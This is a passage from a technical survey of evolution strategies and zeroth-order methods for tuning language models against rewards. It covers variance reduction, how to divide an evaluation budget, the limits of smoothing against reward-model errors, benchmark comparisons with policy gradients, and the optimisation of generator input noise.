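For example, a developer might score $\theta+\sigma\varepsilon$ and $\theta-\sigma\varepsilon$ on 200 prompts each, using a reward model whose scores for single answers have a standard deviation $s_1$ of 1.0. With unlimited scoring, the two averages would differ by 0.05. With 200 prompts, each average has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{200}\approx0.07$, so their difference has a standard error of 0.1, twice the difference the developer wants to measure.

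If both versions answer the same prompts, their scores tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the two scores for a prompt, and $n$ prompts per side, the variance of the difference is

$$\frac{2s_1^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

A correlation of 0.9 therefore cuts the noise from 0.1 to 0.03. The last column of the table gives the chance that noise makes the worse-scoring side appear better, assuming the noise is normally distributed.

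| Prompts per side | Prompts on the two sides | Noise in the difference | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Different | 0.100 | 31% |
| 200 | Same, ρ = 0.9 | 0.032 | 6% |
| 2,000 | Different | 0.032 | 6% |
| 2,000 | Same, ρ = 0.9 | 0.010 | Below 0.0001% |

Reusing the prompts is worth as much here as scoring ten times as many, and it costs nothing.

How high the correlation can go depends on the source of the variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into two parts:

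$$\operatorname{Var}(r)=\operatorname{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid x]\big)+\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}(r\mid x)\big]$$

Scores vary partly because some prompts get higher scores than others (data noise) and partly because the model can give different answers to the same prompt (prediction noise). Scoring two similar versions of the model on the same prompts cancels most of the data noise between them but none of the prediction noise. For shared prompts alone to produce a correlation of 0.9, about 90% of the variance must therefore come from the prompts.

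This is plausible for a learned reward model, because its training does not fix the constant added to all the scores for a prompt. A developer can check by sampling two answers per prompt from the unperturbed system and correlating their scores across prompts.

Wang's measurements come from benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, testing two models on the same problems typically lowers the standard error of the difference between their scores from 6 percentage points to 4, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. Averaging several answers per problem as well lowers the standard error to 1 or 2 points. On most of the benchmarks Wang studied, prediction noise exceeded the data noise left after pairing, so averaging repeated answers was worthwhile. Perturbed copies of a single model should resemble each other more than the separate models Wang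 compared do.

### Shared seeds and greedy decoding

Besides sharing prompts, two versions can share the random numbers that select their tokens, a technique statisticians call common random numbers. For simulations, *A Min-Max Gradient Search Method for Constrained Simulation Optimization* (2026) gives a bound, valid at any perturbation size, on the variance of the resulting slope estimate.

Common random numbers can greatly reduce the number of evaluations needed. *Sample complexity and scalability of adaptive-sampling trust-region methods for zeroth-order stochastic optimization* (2026) analyses methods that fit a simple model of the objective within a small region of radius $\Delta$. The evaluations needed per point grow as $\Delta^{-4}$ with independent randomness and as $\Delta^{-2}$ with common random numbers. Shrinking the region tenfold therefore multiplies the evaluations per point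 by 10,000 with independent randomness, but only by 100 with common random numbers. This advantage disappears if the method compares a new point's score with an old score of the current point from a different random stream. For the same reason, a developer who uses the unperturbed system's score as a baseline should score that system again on each new batch.

Shared seeds help language models less, because tokens are discrete. Two perturbed copies with the same seed write the same answer until a random number picks a different token for each, after which the answers diverge. For small $\sigma$, the chance that they diverge somewhere in an answer is roughly proportional to $\sigma$, and so is the variance of the score difference. Dividing this variance by $\sigma^2$ gives the noise variance of the slope estimate, which therefore grows as $1/\sigma$, compared with $1/\sigma^2$ for independent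 seeds. Shared seeds help least with long answers, which have more chances to diverge.

Each prompt needs its own seed. If a whole batch draws from one random stream, a single longer answer shifts the random numbers for every prompt after it. Shared randomness is also not guaranteed to reduce variance. The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) shows a case in which coupling two random draws can raise the variance, depending on the function.

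Qiu and colleagues use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. This removes prediction noise but leaves data noise. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and never vary their answers. On another 100 questions from the same source, a score near 50 would typically move by about five, so a lead of two is weak evidence that one model is better.

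Greedy decoding also changes the quantity being measured, whereas averaging and fixed seeds keep the mean score the same. Suppose a model gives its most probable answer 40% of the time, with a score of 2, and its other answers average 0. Its greedy score is 2 and its average score when sampled is 0.8. If a perturbation raises the score of the most probable answer to 2.1 and lowers the average of the others to −0.2, the greedy score rises by 0.1 but the average sampled score falls to 0.72. A developer who trains on greedy answers should check the sampled score from time to time if users will receive sampled answers.

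### Dividing a fixed number of evaluations

Each evaluation now means one scored answer, so the more perturbations a developer limited to $B$ evaluations per update tries, the fewer answers they can score for each. *Confidence-based Ranking with Adaptive Sampling for Noisy Black-Box Optimisation* (2026) gives the example of 1,024 evaluations, where the options range from scoring 1,024 candidates once each to scoring four candidates 256 times each.

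For a locally linear objective with independent noise, the variance of a single score is $s_1^2$. Averaging $m=B/K$ answers per perturbation reduces it to $s_1^2K/B$. The expected squared error of the population estimate is then about

$$\frac{d}{K}\left(\|g\|^2+\frac{s_1^2K}{B\sigma^2}\right)=\frac{d\|g\|^2}{K}+\frac{d\,s_1^2}{B\sigma^2}$$

For a fixed $B$, the $K$ in the noise term cancels because averaging each perturbation's score over more answers makes the score more accurate but leaves proportionally fewer perturbations to average over. The direction term still falls as $K$ rises, so by this formula it is best to use as many directions as possible, with one answer each.

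How much this matters depends on which term is larger. The next table gives the squared error as a multiple of $d\|g\|^2$ for a gradient of length 20, $\sigma=0.001$, $s_1=1$ and 6,000 evaluations. The last column assumes pairing removes 90% of the noise variance.

| Perturbations | Answers per perturbation | Direction term | Total error | Total error with pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,000 | 0.167 | 0.583 | 0.208 |
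| 30 | 200 | 0.033 | 0.450 | 0.075 |
| 300 | 20 | 0.003 | 0.420 | 0.045 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.417 | 0.042 |

Without pairing, increasing the number of perturbations from 30 to 6,000 reduces the error by only 7%, because noise already dominates. With pairing, the same increase reduces the error by 44%, and 300 perturbations are enough for most of that reduction.

Two measurements agree with parts of the formula. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026) isolates the direction term by scoring 1,000 perturbations of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-weight language model, on one fixed batch of 128 film reviews with a supervised loss. The variance of the estimate fell in proportion to $1/K$. The paper also reports that the variance equals the median gradient at about 256 perturbations, but the two have different units, so rescaling the loss would change that number.

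*Sample-Adaptive Zeroth-Order Post-Training* (2026) proves that the variance of the gradient estimate has two terms for methods such as MeZO, which score a whole batch along one shared direction. The first term, $(d+1)\|g\|^2$, comes from the choice of direction, and a larger batch does not reduce it. The second comes from differences between examples and shrinks in inverse proportion to the batch size.

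#### Reasons to keep some repeats

One answer per perturbation is rarely practical. Changing the weights takes time, and hardware generates many answers in parallel more efficiently than one. If setting up each perturbation takes as long as scoring $c_0$ answers, the error is smallest with

$$m=\frac{s_1\sqrt{c_0}}{\sigma\|g\|}$$

answers per perturbation. For the example above with $c_0=4$, this is 100 answers without pairing and about 32 with it. Batches of this size are therefore reasonable even though the simpler formula recommends a single answer.

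Sharing prompts creates a second limit. If all 6,000 perturbations were scored on a single prompt, the update would improve the system on that prompt and perhaps on no other. Mirrored pairs avoid this because the two sides of a pair can share prompts while different pairs use different prompts. Methods without mirrored pairs need a reasonably large common batch. *DART-ES*, for instance, scores the whole population on the same prompts in each update.

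The budget also has to cover the whole run, and Wang and Lu (2026) point out in *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies* that scoring every candidate $k$ times divides the number of updates by $k$. They study methods that rank the candidates and keep the best. The comparisons that matter most in these methods are between candidates near the cut-off, which usually have similar scores. With $s_1=1$ and a gap of 0.05, ranking two candidates correctly 95% of the time takes about 2,200 answers each, or 220 with a paired correlation of 0.9. Halving the gap quadruples both numbers.

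Wang and Lu instead score each candidate about once, estimate the probability that it belongs among the best, and use that probability as its weight. They report consistent gains on noisy test functions, control tasks and hyperparameter tuning when noise often changes the ranking and few evaluations are available. When the ranking is already reliable, their method switches back to ordinary ranks. They argue for the method partly because CMA-ES needs many updates to learn the shape of its perturbations. That reason doesn't apply to the fixed perturbations common in language-model tuning.

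*An Adaptive Re-evaluation Method for Evolution Strategy under Additive Noise* (2024) chooses the number of repeat evaluations during the run by maximising a lower bound on the expected improvement per evaluation. The method therefore adds repeats only when they should bring enough improvement to justify the extra evaluations.

Using more perturbations per update can also waste compute. *An Educated Guess* (2026) compares 1 to 32 perturbations per step on image classifiers, without a reward model. When every run used the same total number of forward passes, no method gained more than a point from extra perturbations, and all did worse with eight or more. One of the more robust methods fell from 46.6% accuracy with one perturbation to 28.1% with 32. However, all runs kept the learning rate chosen for a single perturbation. This understates the value of extra perturbations, which help mainly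 by allowing larger steps. When the compute per step was fixed, a few perturbations on a smaller batch worked best, as the budget formula predicts.

### Full-length steps from pure noise

Z-scoring gives every update a length of about $\alpha\sqrt{d/K}$, even when the scores are pure noise. In that case the updates go in independent random directions, so after $t$ updates the system is about $\alpha\sqrt{td/K}$ from where it started.

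*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* compares this prediction with real training runs that used rule-based rewards. For a Qwen3 model with 4.02 billion weights, $\alpha=0.00075$ and $K=30$, a run on pure noise should move 8.7 units per update and 87 units in 100 updates. When trained on arithmetic puzzles, the model moved 87.3 units in 100 updates, while its accuracy rose from 20.5% to about 75%. For both this model and a Llama model with 3.2 billion weights, the squared distance grew over 500 updates at a rate within 4% of the prediction.

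A run that learns and a run on noise are therefore almost impossible to distinguish by how far the weights move. The paper's formula for a linear objective shows why. If $q$ is the share of the score variance that comes from the slope, the expected share of the squared step length that lies along the gradient is

$$\frac{1+(K+1)q}{d+(K+1)q}$$

With $K=30$, this rises from $1/d$ for pure noise to about $32/d$ for perfect scores. When $d$ is 4 billion, both are too small to see in the total.

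*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) attributes the loss of earlier skills during training with evolution strategies to large updates that change nearly every weight. Updates driven by noise in the scores can therefore contribute to forgetting, since they add to this drift without improving performance on the task.

#### Rescoring the same perturbations

To find out whether the scores contain a signal, a developer can save the $K$ seeds from one update, score the same perturbations again on new prompts with new sampling seeds, and correlate the two sets of scores. If the repeatable differences between perturbed versions have variance $v$ and the noise in each score has variance $s^2$, the expected correlation is

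$$\frac{v}{v+s^2}$$

For example, suppose the slope creates a spread of 0.02 between versions. With 200 shared prompts, $s_1=1$ and a correlation of 0.9 between versions, the noise in each score is 0.022 and the expected correlation between the two sets is 0.44. With only 20 prompts, the expected correlation between the sets drops to 0.07.

Perturbations in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so this correlation almost equals the cosine of the angle between the updates computed from the two sets of scores. At a correlation of 0.07, rescoring the same perturbations would produce an update nearly perpendicular to the first.

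A correlation computed from thirty scores that are pure noise has a standard deviation of about 0.19, so a single test can estimate a correlation of 0.44 only roughly and cannot distinguish one of 0.07 from zero. Averaging the correlations from ten updates reduces the standard deviation to 0.06. If the average stays near zero, the developer should score more prompts or use larger perturbations.

The second batch must contain new prompts, because with greedy decoding, rescoring on the old prompts reproduces every score and gives a correlation of 1, even if the differences would vanish on other prompts. New prompts do not reveal errors in the reward model, though. If the reward model gives longer responses a bonus, that bonus is as repeatable as a real improvement and raises the correlation in the same way.

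### Accurate reward models with a flat objective

Weak signals can also come from the reward model itself. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a language model's own answers to a prompt. A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still give all the likely ones nearly the same score. The objective is then almost flat around the current system. Razin and colleagues prove that, under a policy gradient, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the average reward variance to the power $-1/3$. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this lower bound tenfold.

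They tested the idea with learned rewards on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, using another reward model in place of human preferences. One reward model ranked answers perfectly but had a reward variance of only 0.11. Training with it raised the simulated human preference score more slowly than training with reward models whose variances were between 0.31 and 0.63, although these ranked only 59% to 66% of the language model's own answer pairs correctly. With enough training, the gains from the less accurate models levelled off sooner, and the preference score could then fall.

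For a z-scored zeroth-order method, low reward variance should be a smaller obstacle. If a reward model compresses the scores of all likely answers by a factor of ten, both the slope and the noise from sampled answers shrink tenfold, so $q$ and the update stay the same. This does not hold when some of the noise comes from elsewhere, such as a random judge or rounding in the reward model's output, because that noise does not shrink with the slope. Razin and colleagues used policy gradients, so their experiments do not test this argument.

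Reward variance also depends on the language model, and in their experiments different language models did best with different reward models. The rescoring test should therefore use the system the developer plans to tune.

### Which reward-model errors smoothing removes

Averaging over perturbations can weaken a repeatable error, but only if the error is narrow. Smoothing multiplies the height of a Gaussian peak of width $w$ by $w/\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}$ in each dimension, so in $d$ dimensions a false peak in the reward model's scores keeps the fraction

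$$\left(\frac{w^2}{w^2+\sigma^2}\right)^{d/2}$$

With $w=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.3$, this is 32% in one dimension and 0.001% in ten. The peak also widens, so its slope falls even further: in one dimension, the steepest slope falls to 10% of its original value.

The $d$ in this formula counts only the directions in which the error is narrow. A model may have billions of weights, but if the false bonus depends on only two combinations of them, smoothing reduces it by as much as it would in two dimensions. Smoothing also requires perturbations that change the outputs enough to lose the bonus. If a reward model overrates a particular phrase and every perturbed model still writes that phrase, smoothing does not reduce the error.

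Smoothing can matter more for slopes than for scores. Suppose a reward model's error in one direction is a sine wave with amplitude 0.01 and wavelength 0.01. The error changes a score by at most 0.01, but its slope reaches 6.3. If the true slope is 1, the gradient from backpropagation will often have the wrong sign. Gaussian smoothing multiplies the error by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the smoothing scale and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. With $\sigma=0.001$, 82% of the error remains, but with $\sigma=0.01$ only about three billionths does. A scale chosen solely to balance noise against smoothing bias may be too small to remove such an error.

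*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the gradients of learned reward models as sharp and brittle. That would fit this picture, but the paper cites earlier work for the claim and does not measure the sharpness. A two-dimensional illustration by Kim and colleagues also fits. In it, zeroth-order updates reached the best peak, while gradient updates stopped at nearby peaks.

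Smoothing barely reduces a broad error. Suppose a bonus for length extends over a range of about 500 words, and the perturbations change the length of answers by about 20 words. The one-dimensional formula gives $500/\sqrt{500^2+20^2}$, so 99.9% of the bonus remains. If the bonus is linear in the parameters, smoothing does not change it at all.

Smoothing protects against a narrow error in the reward model, which only a few solutions in the distribution can exploit, but not against an error that raises the scores of the whole distribution. This limits a claim by Qiu and colleagues that evolution strategies are harder to hack because they optimise a distribution of solutions instead of a single one.

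Optimising without the reward model's gradient does not by itself avoid the model's errors. Lee and colleagues compared several ways of tuning Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to raise a learned aesthetic score, and checked the results with ImageReward, a separate reward model. DRaFT, which backpropagates through the reward model, raised the aesthetic score from 5.40 to 7.22, while the ImageReward score fell from 0.90 to 0.19. DDPO, a policy-gradient method that uses only the scores, raised the aesthetic score to 6.83, while the ImageReward score fell to 0.27. The final ImageReward scores have large standard deviations, 0.64 for DRaFT and 1.01 for DDPO, so we can't tell from them which method did more harm.

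An aesthetic reward model gives a finished picture the same score every time, so rescoring would not have revealed the model's error. Detecting it requires a measure that does not share the error, such as human ratings, a separately trained reward model or an ensemble of reward models.

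## Tuning the weights of a language model

Most published runs of evolution strategies on language models use rule-based rewards. There is much less evidence on learned reward models, and it comes mainly from ZOPrO, which chooses its perturbations differently from evolution strategies.

### What the machines do

Qiu and colleagues run the z-scored update on several processes in parallel, each with its own copy of the model. The main process draws 30 random seeds and divides them among the processes. For each seed in turn, a process perturbs its copy, scores it and restores the weights. It perturbs and restores the weights in place, one layer at a time, so it holds only one layer's noise in memory. Storing all 30 perturbations for a model with 7 billion two-byte weights would take 420 GB.

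Once all 30 scores are available, the main process adds the weighted perturbations to its weights one by one, and the other processes copy the result. Machines with slow connections can skip the copying, because each can rebuild the update from the 30 seeds and 30 scores. The seeds and scores fit in less than 400 bytes, while a gradient for the same model takes 14 GB.

Rounding can ruin the update if the weights are in bfloat16. With $\alpha=0.0005$ and $K=30$, one perturbation typically changes a weight by about 0.000017. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.00012 apart, so any change below 0.00006 rounds away. Adding the perturbations one by one would lose nearly all of them, so the developer should sum a layer's 30 contributions in 32-bit numbers before adding them to the weights. That sum is typically 0.00009, still smaller than the gap between values, so a 32-bit master copy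 of the weights is safer if memory allows. Subtracting the noise also doesn't always restore a weight exactly, but reloading a clean copy now and then stops these errors from building up.

Seeding can also restrict the update. In their implementation, Qiu and colleagues reset the generator before every layer, using the same seed throughout a given perturbed model. Layers of the same shape then receive identical noise, and because the update is a weighted sum of the perturbations, all of these layers change by the same matrix over the whole run. In preliminary experiments, fully independent noise did not perform significantly differently. Resetting the generator once per perturbed model, as in their pseudocode, removes the restriction with no overhead.

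A learned reward model needs only the text of the answers, so it can run on a separate machine.

### Countdown

Qiu and colleagues test mainly on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. From 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, it can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The reward comes from a rule that checks the answer, not from a learned reward model.

The experiments covered seven models, all tuned with $\sigma=0.001$, $\alpha=0.0005$ and 30 perturbations. With 200 training problems and 500 updates, each run required scoring 3 million answers, and the policy-gradient runs also stopped after 3 million. The table gives accuracy on 2,000 test problems. The GRPO column shows the best of three versions. Dr.GRPO is a variant of GRPO that does not divide the rewards by their standard deviation and, here, has no KL penalty.

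| Model | Untuned | PPO | GRPO | Dr.GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 13.0% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7% | 14.2% | 27.8% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0% | 20.1% | 37.8% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 57.0% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.9% | 13.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2% | 35.3% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
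| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 50.2% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies scored highest on every model. Their lead over the best policy gradient method ranged from 0.9 points on the smallest Qwen model, which is within sampling error, to 16.7 points on the 3B model.

The policy-gradient scores depend heavily on the software. On the 3B model, GRPO reached at most 32.5% with GRPO-Zero, a small open-source implementation, and 37.8% with the VERL library. On the smallest Qwen model, switching to VERL raised GRPO from 0.5% to 13.0%, a gain much larger than evolution strategies' lead on that model. Qiu and colleagues chose the KL penalty and learning rate for PPO and GRPO-Zero from four combinations per model. The VERL runs, which supplied most of the strongest baselines, seem to have used standard settings, so more tuning could narrow the gap. But the policy gradients also used more compute,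 because the comparison matched the number of answers and they need a backward pass for each one.

ES loses its lead on competition mathematics. Qiu and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B using a rule that checks the final answer as the reward, then compared it with three published policy-gradient models on five benchmarks. The best of three ES checkpoints averages 48.3%, against 49.6% for the Dr.GRPO model, 45.1% for the GRPO model, 40.8% for the PPO model and 26.5% for the untuned model. The researchers picked the ES checkpoints partly by their scores on these same benchmarks, so the ES results are probably a little inflated.

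Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies suit tasks like Countdown because all-or-nothing rewards make the objective jagged, and perturbing the weights smooths it directly, though they note that direct evidence for this is still missing. If they are right, evolution strategies may have less of an advantage with a learned reward model, which can give partial credit to an imperfect answer.

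### Why longer tasks might favour evolution strategies

Suppose a model takes $H$ actions and gets a single score $R$ at the end. With a baseline $b$, a simple policy-gradient estimate is

$$\hat g_{\text{PG}}=(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{H}u_t,\qquad u_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where $u_t$ is the change in the weights that makes action $a_t$ more likely in situation $s_t$. The same score multiplies the term for every action, including those that made no difference. If each $u_t$ has total variance $v$, the terms are uncorrelated, and the score depends only weakly on any one of them, then

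$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g_{\text{PG}})\approx H\,v\,\operatorname{Var}(R)$$

Evolution strategies draw one perturbation for the whole episode:

$$\hat g_{\text{ES}}=(R-b)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat g_{\text{ES}})\approx\frac{d}{\sigma^2}\operatorname{Var}(R)$$

The number of actions does not appear in the second formula. Zheng and colleagues use this argument, which they take from Salimans and colleagues, to conclude that evolution strategies should improve relative to policy gradients as tasks get longer.

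The terms are uncorrelated if the model samples its actions from its current policy, because each $u_t$ then averages zero given everything that came before. The other assumptions can fail. If one move is decisive, the score depends strongly on that action. If the model is nearly certain of its later moves, $v$ is tiny for those moves, so extra actions add little variance. The comparison also assumes that $\operatorname{Var}(R)$ is about the same for both methods, but perturbing weights and sampling actions can spread the scores quite differently.

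Even if every assumption holds, the argument predicts only a trend, not the episode length at which evolution strategies overtake a policy gradient. For 4 billion weights and $\sigma=0.001$, $d/\sigma^2$ is $4\times10^{15}$, so evolution strategies start with a very large variance, which is tolerable only because most of it lies in directions that hardly affect the score. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Vemula and colleagues with a similar trade-off, in which the difficulty of exploring weights grows with the square of their number and the difficulty of exploring actions grows with the fourth power of the episode length.

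#### PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies on Sudoku

Zheng and colleagues tested the trend on the Sudoku puzzles they had used to test their decay schedules, again tuning Qwen3.5-4B with task success as the reward. They compared PPO and GRPO with their method, Agentic ESOpt, which uses the schedule that decays to a positive floor.

| Method | Memory | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
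| Untuned model | 8.4 GB | 63.5% | 31.3% | 10.4% |
| PPO | 89.4 GB | 90.6% | 56.3% | 0.0% |
| GRPO | 58.9 GB | 85.4% | 67.7% | 40.6% |
| Agentic ESOpt | 8.4 GB | 89.6% | 62.5% | 53.1% |

PPO did best on the shortest puzzles, GRPO on the middle ones and Agentic ESOpt on the longest. Zheng and colleagues attribute PPO's collapse at 15 steps to its value network, which had only the final result to learn from and never gave useful predictions. GRPO's games on these puzzles reached the 45-turn limit by the sixtieth update. Agentic ESOpt's games averaged 15.4 turns, close to the minimum.

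This crossover fits the argument, but the differences are small for a test set of 32 puzzles. With a fixed perturbation scale, evolution strategies led GRPO on the longest puzzles by only two points, which is less than one puzzle, so most of the lead comes from the schedule. GRPO was also sensitive to how moves were sampled during training. The table shows the better of two sampling methods, and the other solved only 44.8% of puzzles at 10 steps and 30.2% at 15. Longer puzzles also have more missing cells, so the number of turns is not the only thing that makes them harder.

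#### Memory, time and the cost of a reward model

The memory saving is much larger than any of these differences in accuracy. GRPO needed seven times as much memory as evolution strategies, and more than the 51.8 GB that Zheng and colleagues list for a model with 27 billion weights. However, the 8.4 GB figure for evolution strategies probably leaves out the working memory for generating text, because 4 billion weights at two bytes each already occupy roughly that much. A learned reward model of the same size on the same machine would add another 8.4 GB to both methods and reduce the ratio from seven to four. A KL penalty would reduce it further, to less than three, because evolution strategies would then need a reference copy of the model, which GRPO's figure probably already includes.

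On four H100 GPUs, Agentic ESOpt took 3.1, 5.8 and 9.4 hours for the three puzzle lengths, compared with 5.4, 13.1 and 19.0 hours for GRPO, even though it played 32 games per puzzle and GRPO played 8. For a model with $P$ weights, a forward pass takes about $2P$ arithmetic operations per token and a backward pass about $4P$. GRPO needs a forward pass through the model, another through the reference copy, and a backward pass, for a total of about $8P$, while evolution strategies need only the forward pass through the model, about $2P$.

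At equal token counts, the fourfold larger population therefore requires the same arithmetic. The measured totals were close, at 9.4 and 10.9 quintillion operations for the longest puzzles. Most of the time saved must come from how efficiently the software used the GPUs, and a better GRPO implementation might reduce the difference.

If the learned reward model is as large as the model being trained, scoring adds $2P$ per token to both methods, for totals of $4P$ for evolution strategies and $10P$ for GRPO. With the same compute, evolution strategies could then score 2.5 times as many answers as GRPO, instead of four times as many.

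#### Tool use and web browsing

Zheng and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-weight model to use a Python interpreter for mathematics, and image-analysis tools for questions about documents. Agentic ESOpt used about half as much model compute as GRPO. This experiment also used no learned reward model, and the table gives average accuracy.

| Task | Untuned | GRPO | Agentic ESOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
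| Held-out mathematics problems | 63.0% | 68.8% | 76.8% |
| AIME 2026, a mathematics competition | 55.8% | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| Questions about documents | 40.3% | 48.0% | 52.5% |

GRPO also reduced the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts, from 86.7% to 76.7%, while Agentic ESOpt raised it to 96.7%. There were 30 problems, so each change amounts to three problems. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* also reports that evolution strategies cover more problems than GRPO. Coverage matters when a system draws several answers and uses a reward model to choose one, because at least one of the answers has to be good.

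Agentic ESOpt raised a 27-billion-weight model's success rate on 165 web-browsing tasks from 29.5% to 36.2%, using four 80 GB GPUs. Zheng and colleagues did not compare it with a policy gradient, because tuning all the weights that way was impractical on this hardware. A policy gradient that trains only low-rank adapters needs much less memory and would have been a useful comparison.

### ZOPrO and a learned reward model

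In *Visualising Policy-Reward Interplay to Inform Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation of Large Language Models*, Galatolo, Dai and colleagues (2025) used ZOPrO to tune language models against a learned reward model. They describe ZOPrO as the first zeroth-order method applied to preference optimisation of language models, and note that earlier zeroth-order work concentrated on classification and question answering.

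In their set-up, the reward model changes during the run. In each iteration, the developer tunes the language model against the current reward model. The tuned model then writes two answers to every prompt, and a judge picks the better one. The developer updates the reward model on these new pairs, which reduces distribution shift.

Before designing ZOPrO, Galatolo and colleagues studied how the two networks change during ordinary gradient training. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, and saved the weights as it trained. They had planned to use PPO, but the model easily collapsed into writing only end-of-text tokens, so they switched to RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each answer's score with the average for the other answers to the same prompt. They also tested an online version of DPO, which trains directly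 on preferences between pairs of answers.

They draw two conclusions: the language model's change in one iteration resembles its change in the next, and it is orthogonal to the reward model's change. ZOPrO uses both to choose its perturbations. Let $\Delta\pi$ be the language model's total change over the previous iteration and $\Delta R$ the reward model's change in the weights that the two networks have in common. ZOPrO draws normal noise, removes the part that lies along $\Delta R$, and calls the rest $u$. It then forms

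$$\hat z=a\,\Delta\pi+\sqrt{1-a^2}\,u$$

where $a$ falls from 1 to 0 during each iteration. The rest is the usual two-sided estimate, with perturbations based on $\hat z$ and the objective from RLOO.

At the start of an iteration, when $a=1$, comparing the two scores only tests whether to go further in the direction of the last iteration or to turn back. As $a$ falls, the method tries more new directions. Reusing $\Delta\pi$ could help a great deal, because a random direction in a billion dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.00003 with the gradient. A previous change with a cosine of only 0.01 would be about 300 times better aligned. Galatolo and colleagues use the change over a whole iteration because single zeroth-order updates are too noisy to reuse in this way.

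Removing the part along $\Delta R$ can hardly matter, because it is only one direction out of a billion. The orthogonality is weak evidence of any special relation between the networks, since unrelated vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The evidence for reusing $\Delta\pi$ is not strong either. Galatolo and colleagues found no direct statistical correlation and relied partly on two- and three-dimensional projections of the weights.

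Reusing the last direction is also risky with a learned reward model. If one iteration made answers longer because the reward model overrates length, the next begins by testing even longer answers. Updating the reward model between iterations may correct this, but only if the judge doesn't also overrate length.

Galatolo and colleagues tested ZOPrO on summarisation, translation and conversation. ZOPrO consistently raised the reward and took about as long to converge as first-order methods, while using less memory and completing each iteration faster. However, it fell short of some state-of-the-art methods. These results show that a method with two evaluations per step can raise a learned reward on open-ended text, but they are weaker evidence that people would prefer the answers.

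The tests with larger populations do not fill this gap, because Qiu and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues took their rewards from rules or task success. Another candidate is ESSA, an evolutionary alignment method that Korotyshova and colleagues proposed in 2025. Zheng and colleagues group it with methods for adapting models from few examples.

### When to choose evolution strategies

For single answers scored by a learned reward model, a policy gradient is the better first choice if it fits in memory. Zheng and colleagues favour evolution strategies for long tasks, but say that in earlier work on single-turn reasoning these performed slightly worse than policy gradients. Countdown is an exception, but its reward is all-or-nothing, whereas a reward model gives graded scores.

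If a policy gradient on all the weights does not fit in memory, evolution strategies are the natural alternative, but a developer should first check whether a policy gradient on low-rank adapters would fit. If the reward model and a reference copy of the language model share the same GPUs, they may use up much of the memory that evolution strategies save.

Evolution strategies also suit long episodes with a single score at the end, provided that the episodes are fast and inexpensive to run. Zheng and colleagues warn that the method needs more episodes, so a slow environment can cancel the savings on the model's side. Fees for a paid reward model can cancel them too. At a tenth of a cent per score, a run of 3 million answers like those on Countdown would cost $3,000.

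They are also easy to tune. Qiu and colleagues used one setting for all seven models on Countdown, and Zheng and colleagues stayed close to the same values in most of their experiments. Neither group used a learned reward model, so a developer who uses one should still test the perturbation scale before a long run.

If both methods fit, a short trial of each is more informative than the published comparisons. Both should get the same number of GPU hours, including time spent choosing settings, because better settings changed GRPO's scores by more than ten points in several of these experiments. The developer should then compare the two models using human ratings or a separately trained reward model, not the training score.

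## Optimising the input noise of image and protein generators

With the prompt fixed, a deterministic generator's picture $G(z)$ depends only on the noise vector $z$, so a developer who wants one good picture can search for a better $z$ instead of changing the generator's weights.

The simplest search, best-of-N, draws $N$ noise vectors, generates a picture from each, and keeps the one with the highest score. It works with any reward, but its returns shrink quickly. If scores are normally distributed, going from 100 pictures to 3,200 raises the best score only from 2.5 to 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. The draws are independent, so finding a good picture doesn't help to find a better one.

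Noise optimisation starts from one vector and improves it in steps. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) divides these methods into gradient-free methods and gradient-based ones, which backpropagate from the score to the noise.

### Why the noise has to look Gaussian

During training, the generator only receives vectors whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. If such a vector has 16,384 entries, its length averages 128, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A vector of length 100 would practically never occur in training, so the generator may turn it into nonsense that the reward model happens to score highly.

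Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) show in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* that optimising the noise can produce images that contradict the prompt. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 the prompt "black duck" and used a rule-based reward for average image brightness. After 50 gradient steps, the duck was white. They attribute such failures to noise vectors drifting into regions where Gaussian samples almost never fall.

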